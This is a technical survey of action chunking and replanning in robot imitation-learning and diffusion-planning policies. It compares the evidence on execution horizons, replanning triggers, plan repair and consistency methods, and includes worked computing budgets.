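The execution horizon is one of the easiest settings to change because changing it doesn't require retraining the model. Suppose a policy predicts 15 actions at 10 Hz. If the robot executes one action before it queries the policy again, it can respond to a slipping part within about 0.1 seconds, but if it executes all 15, it may follow an outdated plan for 1.5 seconds.

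Frequent queries also carry a risk, because each one gives an imperfect model another chance to produce a bad plan. A task of 300 time steps takes 300 queries at a horizon of 1 and 20 at a horizon of 15. If each query had an independent 1% chance of producing a ruinous plan, 95% of runs would include at least one such plan at a horizon of 1 and 18% at a horizon of 15. In practice, the risk varies between queries and is not independent, and the later actions in a long sequence are harder to predict, so the best horizon usually lies between the extremes.

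Action chunking means having the robot execute a sequence of actions, called a chunk, without a new query. As the execution horizon grows, success often rises and then falls. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for a simulated arm that attaches a leg to a table, with success peaking at 6 actions, or 0.6 seconds.

The curve falls on the right because the robot reacts too late. The fall on the left is more surprising and can be large. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured 28.0% success on a simulated tool-hanging task with one action per query and 75.2% with the best chunk length. Computing delays can't be the cause, because the simulator waits while the policy computes.

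Researchers disagree about the main cause of the loss. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues attribute it to compounding error, while Zeng and colleagues attribute most of it to demonstrators who rely on memory that the policy lacks. If compounding error is the cause, the robot should keep executing chunks until the policy has learned to recover. If missing memory is the cause, a policy given more of the recent past could replan at every step.

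### Why executing a chunk can limit drift

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that chunking works when the robot is incrementally stable in open loop, so that two runs with the same actions converge. Let $C$ and $\rho$ be the constants of that stability, and let $L$ limit how fast a policy's action changes with the state. If the robot executes chunks of length

$$\ell > \frac{\log P(L, C)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

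where $P$ is a polynomial whose coefficients the theorem leaves open, then

$$J_{\text{traj}} \le K\,J_{\text{demo}}$$

The constant $K$ depends on $L$, $C$ and $\rho$ but not on the length of the task. But for policies that react at every step, the trajectory error can grow exponentially even on a stable robot.

A stable robot can shrink a deviation during a chunk, as in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, but a bad reaction from the planner at the next query may enlarge what remains. The chunk has to be long enough for the shrinking to outweigh the enlargement. If each reaction makes a deviation at most 4 times larger and each step within a chunk shrinks it by 10%, 14 steps are enough, because $4 \times 0.9^{14} \approx 0.92$, which is below 1. If the reaction could make the deviation 16 times larger, 27 steps would be enough.

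The required chunk length depends on how strongly the robot damps deviations. Zhang and colleagues describe the required chunks as short because the length grows only with the logarithm of the other constants. But if each step shrinks a deviation by only 1%, the same calculation with a fourfold reaction requires 138 steps. Goyal found that deviations in manipulation tasks seldom shrank clearly, so the theorem's condition may fail even for an arm with a tracking controller.

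The theorem also assumes that each chunk comes from running a policy inside a model of the robot, and that the policy keeps this modelled robot stable. The model doesn't have to be accurate. Ordinary networks output chunks without using such a model, so a builder can't check this condition. Zhang and colleagues still saw the predicted benefit when they tested ordinary networks on the difficult system that Simchowitz and colleagues had designed. Networks with chunk lengths from 1 to 16 all fitted the demonstrations almost perfectly, with a training error of at most one in a million. Frequent feedback still caused errors to grow exponentially during execution, and longer chunks reduced this growth.

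However, a longer chunk doesn't guarantee a smaller error. $J_{\text{demo}}$ covers every action in the chunk, and later actions are harder to predict, so $K\,J_{\text{demo}}$ can rise with chunk length even if $K$ stays fixed.

#### Predicting a chunk without executing it

A policy that predicts 16 actions but executes only the first before predicting again still reacts to the current state at every step. For a smooth policy, this is the kind of reaction that lets errors grow exponentially in the two-system example. Training on longer predictions may improve the network, but the theorem's protection comes from executing actions without reacting to new states.

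#### Robots that are unstable without feedback

In an unstable system, errors can grow while a chunk is being executed. A deviation that grows by 10% per step is 4.6 times larger after a 16-step chunk, before the policy can correct it. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with no tracking controller to stabilise it, and performance collapsed. The lower bound for unstable systems implies that the remedy may have to change the data, for example by adding noise while the demonstrator acts.

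### The tool-hanging experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chunking helps when the demonstrator has no memory and the policy can observe everything. They used the tool-hanging task from Robomimic, in which an arm must assemble a small stand and hang a tool on it.

The researchers first trained a flow-matching policy to act as the demonstrator. It took the full state of the simulation as input and output target positions for a fast controller to track. They removed the policy's randomness, so the same state always led to the same action, and recorded 50 or 100 successful runs. They then trained new networks on these recordings to predict between 4 and 32 actions. For each network, they varied how many of the predicted actions the robot executed, with three trained models per setting and 50 test runs per model.

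Executing a few more actions per query raised success sharply, regardless of prediction length. Longer predictions alone also helped, but less, and the benefit was harder to see with only 50 demonstrations. Very long chunks reduced success. At 20 Hz, executing a chunk of 32 actions leaves the arm without feedback for about 1.6 seconds.

This is good evidence that chunking can help even when the demonstrator has no hidden memory. It doesn't show how much of the benefit in human data has the same cause. Zhang and colleagues say memory probably contributes too, since chunks can keep a policy from stalling where a person paused.

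### Demonstrators who remember more than the policy

A person demonstrating how to insert a part may hold still for ten time steps, check the alignment and then push. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames can't distinguish a two-step pause from a ten-step one, and its training data contains both waiting and pushing for the same view. Researchers call such a demonstrator non-Markovian because the next action depends on more than the current state.

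If the policy copied the proportions in the data, it would push with probability 0.1 at each step, and it would still be waiting after 30 steps in 4% of pauses. Zeng and colleagues found that trained policies do worse, because a policy that repeats a movement once tends to keep repeating it. A chunk that starts just before the pause and ends after it takes the robot through to the push.

Lazzati and colleagues found such a pause in human demonstrations of a drawer-opening task. The demonstrator stopped at the handle, around time step 80, before pulling. A single-step policy predicted the actions about as well as one that used older observations, except at the pause, where its error was much larger.

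#### Replacing the human demonstrator

Zeng and colleagues trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block into position, fitting a gear, and completing four kitchen chores. Each policy received two frames and predicted 15 actions. For each task, they compared human demonstrations with those of an automatic demonstrator that had no memory beyond what the policy could observe. They tested executing from 1 to 15 of the predicted actions before replanning, and ran each checkpoint 500 times at each setting.

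With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the horizon grew in all four tasks. With memoryless demonstrations, a horizon of 1 was best, and success fell almost steadily as the horizon grew. When the robot trained on human demonstrations replanned often, it hovered over the table leg and repeated its approach, or switched between two ways of pushing the block. At long horizons, it missed the socket or failed to react when the table top slid away.

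But people and automatic demonstrators differ in more than memory. In the gear task, Zeng and colleagues added noise to the automatic demonstrator's actions to cover more states, which also reduces compounding error. In the kitchen task, the policy trained on automatic demonstrations received the order of the chores as an extra input, while the policy trained on human data didn't.

The table-leg task provides a cleaner comparison because the researchers kept the robot and the task the same and changed only part of the script. They added hidden path offsets, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements, and the upside-down U returned.

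#### More data and expert corrections

If compounding error caused the drop in performance at short horizons, more data should reduce that drop by covering more of the states the policy reaches. Zeng and colleagues tested the table-leg task with 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 scripted demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations from a memoryless script, the best horizon was 4 actions, so compounding error seems to have mattered there. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations favoured shorter horizons only slightly more, whether or not the script used memory.

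They also trained the policy on corrections of its own mistakes. After each batch of test runs, a person marked the moment when each failed run went wrong, and the script finished the task from that state. The researchers added 40 of these corrections to the original 200 demonstrations, retrained the policy and repeated the process twice more. They did this separately for each of five horizons.

After three rounds, the policy trained on memoryless demonstrations did slightly better at short horizons relative to long ones, while the curve for the policy trained on the script with memory didn't noticeably shift. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless hovering, and they came from a script with the same hidden pauses, so they may have reinforced the ambiguity. These corrections therefore weren't enough, but the test doesn't cleanly measure how much of the original loss came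 from compounding error. Another test with noisy demonstrations gave no clear shift either, and Zeng and colleagues don't treat it as decisive.

### Longer context with shorter chunks

If the policy lacks information about the past, supplying it is a more direct remedy. Zeng and colleagues varied the context length (the number of recent observations the policy receives) from 2 to 20 frames. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, the best horizon fell from 6 actions at 2 frames to 1 or 2 actions at 16 and 20 frames. The gear task, the kitchen task and one version of the block-pushing task showed the same trend.

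Longer context requires more data because a longer input can be unfamiliar in more ways. The network may also learn misleading patterns from the history. With 200 demonstrations from the script with memory, long-context policies still did poorly at horizons below 4. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-context policy reached 93.2% at a horizon below 4, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy at a horizon of 6.

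That lead is small. If each figure comes from 500 runs, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.8 to 6.0 percentage points, and both figures are the best of many settings. The experiment supports the claim that long context allows frequent replanning much more strongly than the claim that it beats well-tuned chunks. In a second simulator for block pushing, success fell substantially as the context grew. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the plain images there made different states look alike.

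The experiments also included two tasks on a real two-armed robot. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle within 30 seconds. In the other, it had to slide a paper slip into a tight plastic bag without creasing it. The policies learned from 516 and 540 human demonstrations. The table gives success over 20 trials per setting, at ten actions per second.

| Task | Context | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
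|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pill | 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| One pill | 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| One pill | 12 frames | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 frames | 75% | 65% | 65% |

In both tasks, the best horizon fell from 8 actions to 2 when the context grew from 2 frames to 8. The rise from 50% to 90% in the pill task is unlikely to be due to chance. But the best long-context policy beat the best short-context policy by only three successful trials in the pill task and one in the paper task, differences that chance could easily explain.

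### What remains in dispute

As one of two explanations for the tool-hanging result, Zeng and colleagues suggest that 50 or 100 demonstrations were too few, so compounding error had an unusually large effect. Their table-leg test supports this, since chunks worked better with 100 memoryless demonstrations but not with 200.

The other explanation is that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successes made the recorded behaviour depend on more than the current state. This is less convincing because the demonstrator was deterministic and the learner received the full state. Dropping failed runs removes some states from the data, but it doesn't change which action the demonstrator takes in the remaining states.

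Zhang and colleagues' work predates these objections but partly addresses them. Their theorem applies even when the state contains everything the demonstrator uses, and in that case extra context would add nothing about the demonstrator's intentions. The success of single-step policies in Zeng and colleagues' tests doesn't contradict the theorem, because the exponential lower bound applies only to some tasks.

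More data doesn't always remove the need for chunks. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on a continuous supply of fresh simulated demonstrations, generated by scripts that imitated human habits, including memory and very uniform movements. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while those that executed chunks of 25 actions succeeded. The result fits both Zeng and colleagues' explanation and compounding error, because an unlimited supply of similar trajectories may still contain few examples of recovery from the policy's own mistakes.

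Lazzati and colleagues defend a third position. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tested policies whose delay is drawn at random at each step. The table gives success rates on a collection of 90 household tasks and on two harder manipulation tasks.

| Task | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
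|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, delayed policies did better than chunks, so committing to a whole sequence wasn't necessary there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because it can show what happened before a pause and because it comes from a time when the robot had drifted less. They attribute the remaining benefit of chunks on harder tasks to an effect like averaging several models, since a chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages. Training several networks and combining them raised success on tool hanging further, to 87.6%.

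Their results also suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. Across the Libero-90 tasks, they found little correlation between how strongly the demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped, so they doubt that longer context alone can replace chunks. But each task had only 50 demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues would also expect compounding error to matter with so few. At 50 to 60 Hz, delayed policies no longer matched chunks unless they executed short groups of about five actions.

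These researchers all accept that both memory and compounding error can matter, but they disagree about which has the larger effect with several hundred or more demonstrations. Repeating the tool-hanging test with 200 to 1,000 memoryless demonstrations would help settle this, but none of the four studies did so.

### When the surroundings move

Most of these tasks involve objects that stay put until the robot touches them. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, on a real arm picking cubes from a conveyor belt. On a belt moving at 5 cm/s, a cube travels 3.75 cm during 15 actions at 20 Hz. Unless the policy predicts that movement, the last action aims at the wrong place.

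Even so, the shortest horizon wasn't always best. A policy from early in training did best with 5 actions per query, at 71% success, while a later checkpoint did best with 15, at 67%. The later checkpoint barely moved at the start of each chunk. When it replanned early, the scene had hardly changed, so it predicted another slow start and stalled. Zeng and colleagues also found that short horizons usually work best with less training. Comparing horizons on a single checkpoint can therefore be misleading.

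The timing of the computation mattered more. At a horizon of 10, policies succeeded in 20% of trials if the robot stopped to wait for each new chunk, while methods that computed the next chunk as the robot moved reached 60% to 75%. Li and colleagues also tried ending chunks early when the sampled actions disagreed, but this never beat the best fixed horizon. Samples can disagree because several actions are equally good, and they can agree just before an object moves away.

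### A procedure for choosing the horizon

Most of the evidence comes from diffusion and flow policies on robot arms, so the numbers below are starting points. Vehicles, and planners that generate whole routes, need their own tests.

1. **Find the longest horizon the surroundings allow.** Divide the position error the task can tolerate by the speed of any movement the policy can't predict, then subtract the computing delay. With a tolerance of 2 cm, a speed of 5 cm/s and a delay of 0.1 seconds, 0.3 seconds remain, or 6 actions at 20 Hz. If the robot has to stop and wait for each plan, fix that before shortening the horizon.

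2. **Test stability over that time.** With the tracking controller running, carry out Goyal's disturbance test twice, once without replanning during the chunk and once with replanning at every step. If the deviation grows during the chunk but shrinks with replanning, shorten the horizon. If it grows only with replanning, a longer chunk may help. If it grows in both tests, changing the horizon won't solve the problem, and the policy needs training on recovery. Goyal treats such measurements as one factor in the choice, since they don't measure whether the policy completes the task.

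3. **Consider the amount of data and its source.** With about 100 demonstrations or fewer, start with a moderate chunk, such as 0.4 seconds. With several hundred from a memoryless script, start at a horizon of 1. The dividing line of 200 comes from one simulated task, and a harder task may need more.

4. **For human demonstrations, compare longer context with longer chunks.** Train one policy with two frames and test it with chunks of about half a second. If there are at least a few hundred demonstrations, train another with 4 to 8 frames and test it at horizons of 1 to 4 actions. Hovering, repetition and sudden changes of route at short horizons suggest that the policy lacks memory. If the longer context lowers success, use fewer frames or collect more data.

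5. **Test the remaining combinations in closed loop.** Choose the checkpoint separately for each horizon and context length, then measure success on new runs. Reliably distinguishing 93.2% from 90.6% takes about 1,700 runs per setting, so a real robot can usually reveal only large differences. Where two settings perform about equally well, prefer the shorter horizon if it doesn't increase drift or constraint violations, because the robot can then respond sooner to a disturbance the tests didn't include.

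## Deciding when and how to replan

With a fixed execution horizon, a planner replans at regular intervals, which suits policies that need only a few denoising steps per query. A planner that generates a whole route may need hundreds of denoising steps for each plan, and replacing a good plan can do harm. Such a planner can keep its plan until a signal suggests it no longer works. The designer has to choose that signal and decide whether the planner should then repair the old plan or start again.

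### Four triggers

| Trigger | The planner replans when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | a set number of time steps has passed | sudden changes between replans |
| Distance | the robot is too far from its planned state | changes ahead that haven't yet moved the robot |
| Likelihood | the diffusion model finds the partly executed plan implausible | hazards absent from the model's input, and bad plans the model considers normal |
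| Estimated value | the expected reward falls unexpectedly | dangers that the reward leaves out, and errors in the value estimate |

Suppose a robot is following its plan when someone closes a door ahead. The distance trigger doesn't fire until the robot reaches the door and stops. The likelihood trigger fires earlier only if the model's input includes the state of the door. The value trigger has the same limit and also needs a reward estimate, which many policies trained by imitation don't have. The distance trigger can also fire unnecessarily when the robot is on its path but behind schedule.

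The best fixed replanning interval varies between tasks. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du et al., 2023) tested Diffuser in a large simulated maze. Its score rose as the interval fell from 250 time steps to 100, then dropped as the interval fell further to 1. But in simulated walking and hopping, *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2025) found that Diffuser did much worse unless it replanned at every time step. One likely reason is that a hopping robot can fall within a few time steps, while a ball in a maze usually has time to return to its path.

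### RDM: repairing a plan or starting again

Zhou and colleagues built RDM, an early diffusion planner that uses likelihood to decide when to replan. As the robot moves, RDM replaces the planned states in the trajectory array with the states the robot actually reached. If the robot has hit a wall, the array contains a jump from the robot's real position to the next planned one. Trajectories in the training data rarely contain such jumps, so the model should assign the array a low likelihood.

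To measure this, RDM adds a little noise to the array and runs one denoising step. It compares the network's result with the ideal result, which it can calculate because it knows the array before the noise. If the two distributions have means $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_q$ and the same variance $\sigma_i^2$, their divergence is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \mu_q - \mu_\theta \rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

RDM averages $D_i$ over three noise levels, which in the mazes are 5, 10 and 15 out of 256. At level 15, the score clearly separated feasible from infeasible trajectories, but at level 60 it stayed low for both. The restoration gap that Lee and colleagues used works with much more noise, but it compares the plan with a complete reconstruction. Settings for one test therefore don't carry over to the other.

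A moderate score triggers a repair and a high score triggers a fresh plan. The listed thresholds, 0.5 for a repair and 0.7 for a fresh plan, fit this reading. But the published pseudocode reverses the inequality, which would replace plausible plans and keep implausible ones. Anyone implementing RDM should check the direction of the inequality on a few known collisions.

#### How the repair works

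To repair a plan, RDM does the following:

1. Remove the time steps already executed and put the robot's current state first.
2. Fill the empty places at the end by repeating the last planned state.
3. Add noise up to an intermediate level, 80 out of 256 in the mazes.
4. Denoise from that level, keeping the current state and the goal fixed.

The noise hides the old plan's details but leaves its rough shape, so the repaired plan tends to follow the same route. This saves computation and keeps the robot from switching between routes, but a repair may not find a way round a blocked corridor. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a repair with 40 steps still hit the wall, while one with 80 avoided it. In a worse case, both repairs failed, and only a fresh plan with 256 steps found a clear route.

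Shorter repairs did well on average. In the largest Multi2D maze, where the goal varies, RDM scored 160.9 with 40-step repairs, 195.4 with 80-step repairs and 197.7 with 256-step repairs. Lengthening the repairs from 80 to 256 steps raised the score by about 1%.

#### Results

The table compares RDM with Diffuser in mazes and with Decision Diffuser elsewhere. Decision Diffuser plans only states, and a separate network computes the action that leads from each state to the next. In the locomotion tests, each action had a 3% chance of being replaced by a random one. RLBench is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with camera input.

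| Test | Earlier planner | RDM |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, small | 113.9 | 133.6 |
| Maze2D, medium | 121.5 | 159.3 |
| Maze2D, large | 123.0 | 185.3 |
| Multi2D, average of three mazes | 129.4 | 167.5 |
| Randomised hopping, average of three datasets | 47.3 | 56.8 |
| Randomised walking, average of three datasets | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| RLBench, open box | 52.9% | 72.0% |
| RLBench, close box | 46.0% | 61.3% |
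| RLBench, close fridge | 84.6% | 98.6% |

Zhou and colleagues report that RDM gains 38% in mazes and 63% in large ones. In their table, the relative gains are 33% for the Maze2D average and 51% for its large maze. In Multi2D, RDM leads by 38.1 points on average and 63.3 points in the large maze, so the reported 38% and 63% are probably point differences written as percentages.

The maze comparison also gives little evidence about which trigger to choose. Zhou and colleagues say in one place that the Diffuser baseline does not replan online and in another that it replans at fixed intervals. They took its scores from Janner and colleagues, who ran the maze tasks from a single plan, so the table almost certainly compares replanning with no replanning. The two systems also differ in plan length and in how they turn states into actions.

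The locomotion tests are fairer because RDM and Decision Diffuser used the same total number of resampling steps. RDM averaged 65.2, Decision Diffuser 53.4, and IQL, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't plan, 61.5. With equal resampling on the hopping robot, a distance trigger did better than fixed intervals, and the likelihood trigger did better still. RDM also beat the distance trigger on other tasks with the same amount of computation, which is more direct evidence for using likelihood.

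Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihood test missed some planning failures, and they suggest combining it with other signals. A distance check takes little enough computation to run at every step, and checking the remaining plan against a current map can reveal new obstacles that the diffusion model doesn't account for.

### Updating the plan a little at every step

Guo and colleagues' Temporal Diffusion Planner (TDP) avoids choosing between an old plan and a new one for most of the run. It leaves more noise in the later parts of the plan. With 20 time steps and 20 noise levels, the next action would be clean, the one after it would have one level of noise, and the last would have 19. After the robot acts, TDP inserts the new state, adds pure noise at the end of the plan and runs one denoising step on the whole plan. That step cleans the next action, so each decision takes one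 pass through the network instead of 20.

Errors can still build up in a plan that TDP never discards, so it starts again when the expected reward falls too far. Let $\mathcal J(\tau_t)$ be the estimated reward from the plan at time $t$, $r$ the reward just received, and $\gamma$ a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. TDP replans when

$$\mathcal J(\tau_t) - r - \gamma\,\mathcal J(\tau_{t+1})$$

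exceeds a threshold. Suppose the old plan promised 50, the robot has received 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the updated plan promises 48, the result is 1.5, which is a small disappointment. If it promises 30, the result is 19.3, which suggests that something has gone wrong. In tests on the hopping robot, this trigger did better than one based on the difference between planned and actual states, on all three datasets.

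TDP averaged 0.069 seconds per decision, compared with 0.733 for Diffuser. It scored 79.4 on locomotion against Diffuser's 77.5, and 61.3 on simulated kitchen tasks against 53.1. It started a new plan only about once every 37 steps in locomotion and once every 62 in the kitchen.

Reusing plans also carries bad ones forward. TDP therefore updates 64 candidates in parallel and repeatedly copies the eight with the highest estimated reward. Without that selection, its average score on the hopping robot fell from 93.7 to 60.7.

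Guo and colleagues also tested replanning at fixed intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps instead of using the automatic trigger. The automatic trigger scored higher on every dataset. Long intervals clearly hurt performance on the two lower-quality datasets, but replanning at every step wasn't always best, and on one dataset the shorter intervals lowered the score. They attribute this to frequent switches between plans, which make the actions discontinuous. They didn't measure the switches, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

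### What replanning adds in large mazes

The more recent *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* compares CompDiffuser and MCDC, two planners that assemble long routes from short pieces. MCDC coordinates the random noise of neighbouring pieces. The paper tests each planner with and without replanning. With replanning on, the planner replans when the robot strays too far from its current subgoal.

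| Maze | CompDiffuser without | CompDiffuser with | MCDC without | MCDC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large | 98.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ball, giant | 52.6% | 68.0% | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 69.8% | 83.6% | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 28.4% | 65.2% | 42.8% | 76.6% |
| Average | 62.3% | 79.1% | 69.6% | 87.6% |

Replanning added about 17 points to CompDiffuser's average and 18 to MCDC's. MCDC led by about the same margin with and without replanning, so better initial plans didn't make replanning unnecessary. The four-legged robot gained much more than the ball. This suggests drift explains much of the gain, since the robot follows a planned path less accurately than the ball does.

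The experiment tests only a distance trigger, so it can't show that distance is the best signal for replanning. Planning in the giant mazes also took 10 to 12 seconds. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real robot would have to stop somewhere safe or keep following the old plan.

### How replanning causes errors

When two routes are equally good, a diffusion model may sample a different one each time it plans. Suppose an arm is 10 steps from a post and has to move 8 cm to either side to clear it. Each step moves it 1 cm sideways. If it keeps to one plan, it ends up 10 cm to one side. If it draws a new plan at every step, and each is equally likely to go left or right, at least nine of the ten plans must go the same way for the arm to clear the post, which happens in only 2% of runs. In practice, a small movement to the left usually makes the next plan more likely to go left, so real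 robots switch sides less often than this. The risk of switching is greatest while the two routes are still close together.

A new plan can also be out of date by the time it has been computed. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and planning takes 0.3 seconds, the plan starts 15 cm behind the arm. Stopping the arm until the plan is ready avoids this but adds pauses that weren't in the demonstrations. Whether or not the arm stops, its motion can jump suddenly where one plan meets the next, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that these jumps are worse when the robot moves during the computation.

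Averaging the old and new plans fails when they pass an obstacle on different sides. Better methods choose or generate a new plan that agrees with the old one.

### Tying the new plan to the old one

#### Choosing a consistent sample

Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, sample many action sequences at each step and pick one that is close to the previous choice. For a new sequence $a$ and the old one $\hat a$, the penalty is

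$$\sum_{k} \rho^{k}\,\lVert a_{t+k} - \hat a_{t+k}\rVert$$

over the time steps they share, with $\rho$ below 1 so that distant actions count less. On its own, this rule could preserve a mistake in the old plan. They therefore add a score that prefers sequences close to the samples of a well-trained model and far from those of a poorly trained one.

Across seven simulated tasks, this raised the success of diffusion policies that replanned at every step by a relative 32%. A separate test shows how much of the loss from frequent replanning this recovers. It used VQ-BeT, a transformer policy, to push a T-shaped block under increasing random disturbance.

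| Method | No disturbance | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executes whole sequences, ordinary sampling | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Executes whole sequences, consistent choice | 66.1% | 31.4% | 16.0% |
| Replans every step, ordinary sampling | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Replans every step, consistent choice | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without disturbance, replanning at every step lowered performance by 15 points, and choosing consistent samples recovered about a third of that loss. Under disturbance, frequent replanning worked better, and choosing consistent samples helped further. With 16 samples, this selection increased computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds.

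#### Generating the rest of the plan around fixed actions

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) treats replanning during execution as an inpainting problem. Its method, real-time chunking, computes the next action sequence while the robot executes the current one. If the computation takes $d$ time steps, the robot will have executed $d$ more actions from the current sequence before the new one is ready. The method therefore freezes those actions and generates the rest of the new sequence to fit them.

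With freezing alone, the new plan can still switch routes soon afterwards, so the method also pulls later actions towards the old plan, with decreasing weight. In an example with 16 actions and a delay of four steps, the first four actions have weight 1, the fifth 0.71, the eighth 0.19 and the eleventh 0.01. The last five have no counterpart in the old plan, so the model generates them freely.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a cable. They ran 480 trials, some with an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, and measured throughput, the share of the task completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking kept the same throughput at every delay, while a robot that waited for each plan slowed steadily as the delay grew. Real-time chunking's lead was statistically significant only with the added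 delays. Under those delays, two versions of averaging made the robot oscillate so strongly that its protective stop triggered.

The drawback is that the robot reacts more slowly. If a part slips just after the camera image for one plan, the robot can't respond until the next computation has started and finished. With $s$ steps between the starts of successive computations, that takes up to $s + d$ steps, and $s$ can't be smaller than $d$. At 50 Hz with a delay of $d = 16$ steps, the wait can reach 0.64 seconds even with the smallest allowed $s$. The pull towards the old plan may slow the response further. The method also takes 97 milliseconds to compute, compared with 76 for ordinary sampling.

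It also depends on predicting the delay. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) points out that the delay varies with the network connection, the processor's workload and the queue of commands. Black and colleagues use the longest recent delay as a safe estimate. If the next delay is longer, the robot runs past the frozen actions and may jump when the new plan arrives.

A variant trains the network to take the frozen actions as input. *πR²* (2026) compares it with a method that ignores the old plan. As the delay tripled, the variant's score fell from 0.36 to 0.19 and the other method's fell from 0.33 to 0.22, so joining the plans smoothly didn't make up for acting on old information. The paper's own method scored between 0.43 and 0.45 at most delays and never below 0.42, because it uses fresh readings of the robot's joints without waiting for the slower camera processing.

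#### Using the path already driven

For cars, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Forcing Planner*, tie each new plan to the last two seconds of actual driving. This doesn't directly preserve the previous plan, but successive plans share most of the same history and so tend to agree. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the history, $\hat\tau_{\text{hist}}$, and one with noise in its place, $\hat\tau_{\text{free}}$. The planner combines them as

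$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{free}} + w\,(\hat\tau_{\text{hist}} - \hat\tau_{\text{free}})$$

A guidance weight of $w = 0.2$ worked better than stronger or weaker guidance. The history also starts out noisy, but it loses its noise faster than the future part of the plan. When the history was noise-free throughout, the car sometimes continued its past movement and reacted slowly to changes.

In simulated city driving on nuPlan, the method reduced average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 18.9% and raised the share of high-speed scenarios that met the comfort limits from 61% to 97%. The overall score rose from 87.87 to 90.33 with non-reactive traffic and from 77.48 to 79.97 with reactive traffic. These gains are relative to Zhang and colleagues' retrained copy of Diffusion Planner, the system they extended. Diffusion Planner's originally published scores were 89.87 and 82.80,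 so the new method scored only about half a point higher than the published result with non-reactive traffic and almost three points lower with reactive traffic.

The car drove more smoothly but was also less safe on one measure. The share of scenarios in which it stayed on the drivable area fell from 97.3% to 92.5% overall, and from 94.9% to 88.8% in right turns. The drop in right turns would fit a car that keeps going straight for too long, though the data don't show the cause. A later version with a different network and sampler reached 98.1% overall, so history guidance doesn't have to cause this problem. But anyone adding it should count departures from the road as well as measure comfort. Combining the two predictions also raised the computing time from 68 to 130 milliseconds, and a car at 20 m/s travels about 1.2 m in the added time.

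Consistency between successive plans is weaker evidence when it is shown on recordings. *ExecDiffuser* includes sequences in which successive plans keep to the same manoeuvre, but each plan starts from a recorded position rather than one the car reached by following the previous plan.

### A worked budget

With RDM's maze settings, a repair takes 80 denoising steps and a fresh plan takes 256. If a run needs ten replans and each denoising step takes 5 milliseconds, replanning takes 4 seconds in total with repairs and 12.8 seconds with fresh plans.

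| Ten replans | Denoising steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 800 | 4.0 s |
| Eight repairs, two fresh plans | 1,152 | 5.8 s |
| All fresh plans | 2,560 | 12.8 s |

Every run also needs 256 denoising steps for its first plan. Likelihood checks add to this, since each takes three passes through the network and a pass takes about as much computation as a denoising step. Checking at every one of 400 time steps takes 1,200 passes, which uses up most of the 1,760 denoising steps saved by repairing. Checking at every fourth time step takes 300 passes, and distance checks at the time steps in between add almost no computation.

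If the planner immediately detects a failed repair and then makes a fresh plan, a repair attempt with success probability $p$ takes $80 + 256(1-p)$ steps on average. That is fewer than 256 whenever $p$ is above about 31%, so trying a repair first usually saves computation.

Trying to repair a plan loses time if the repair fails. A fresh plan takes 1.28 seconds, but a failed repair followed by a fresh plan takes 1.68. At 0.2 m/s, the robot travels about 26 cm in the first case and 34 cm in the second. If it has only 30 cm before the last point where it can recover, it should skip the repair or stop before it starts planning.

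## Dividing a long task with subgoals and shorter plans

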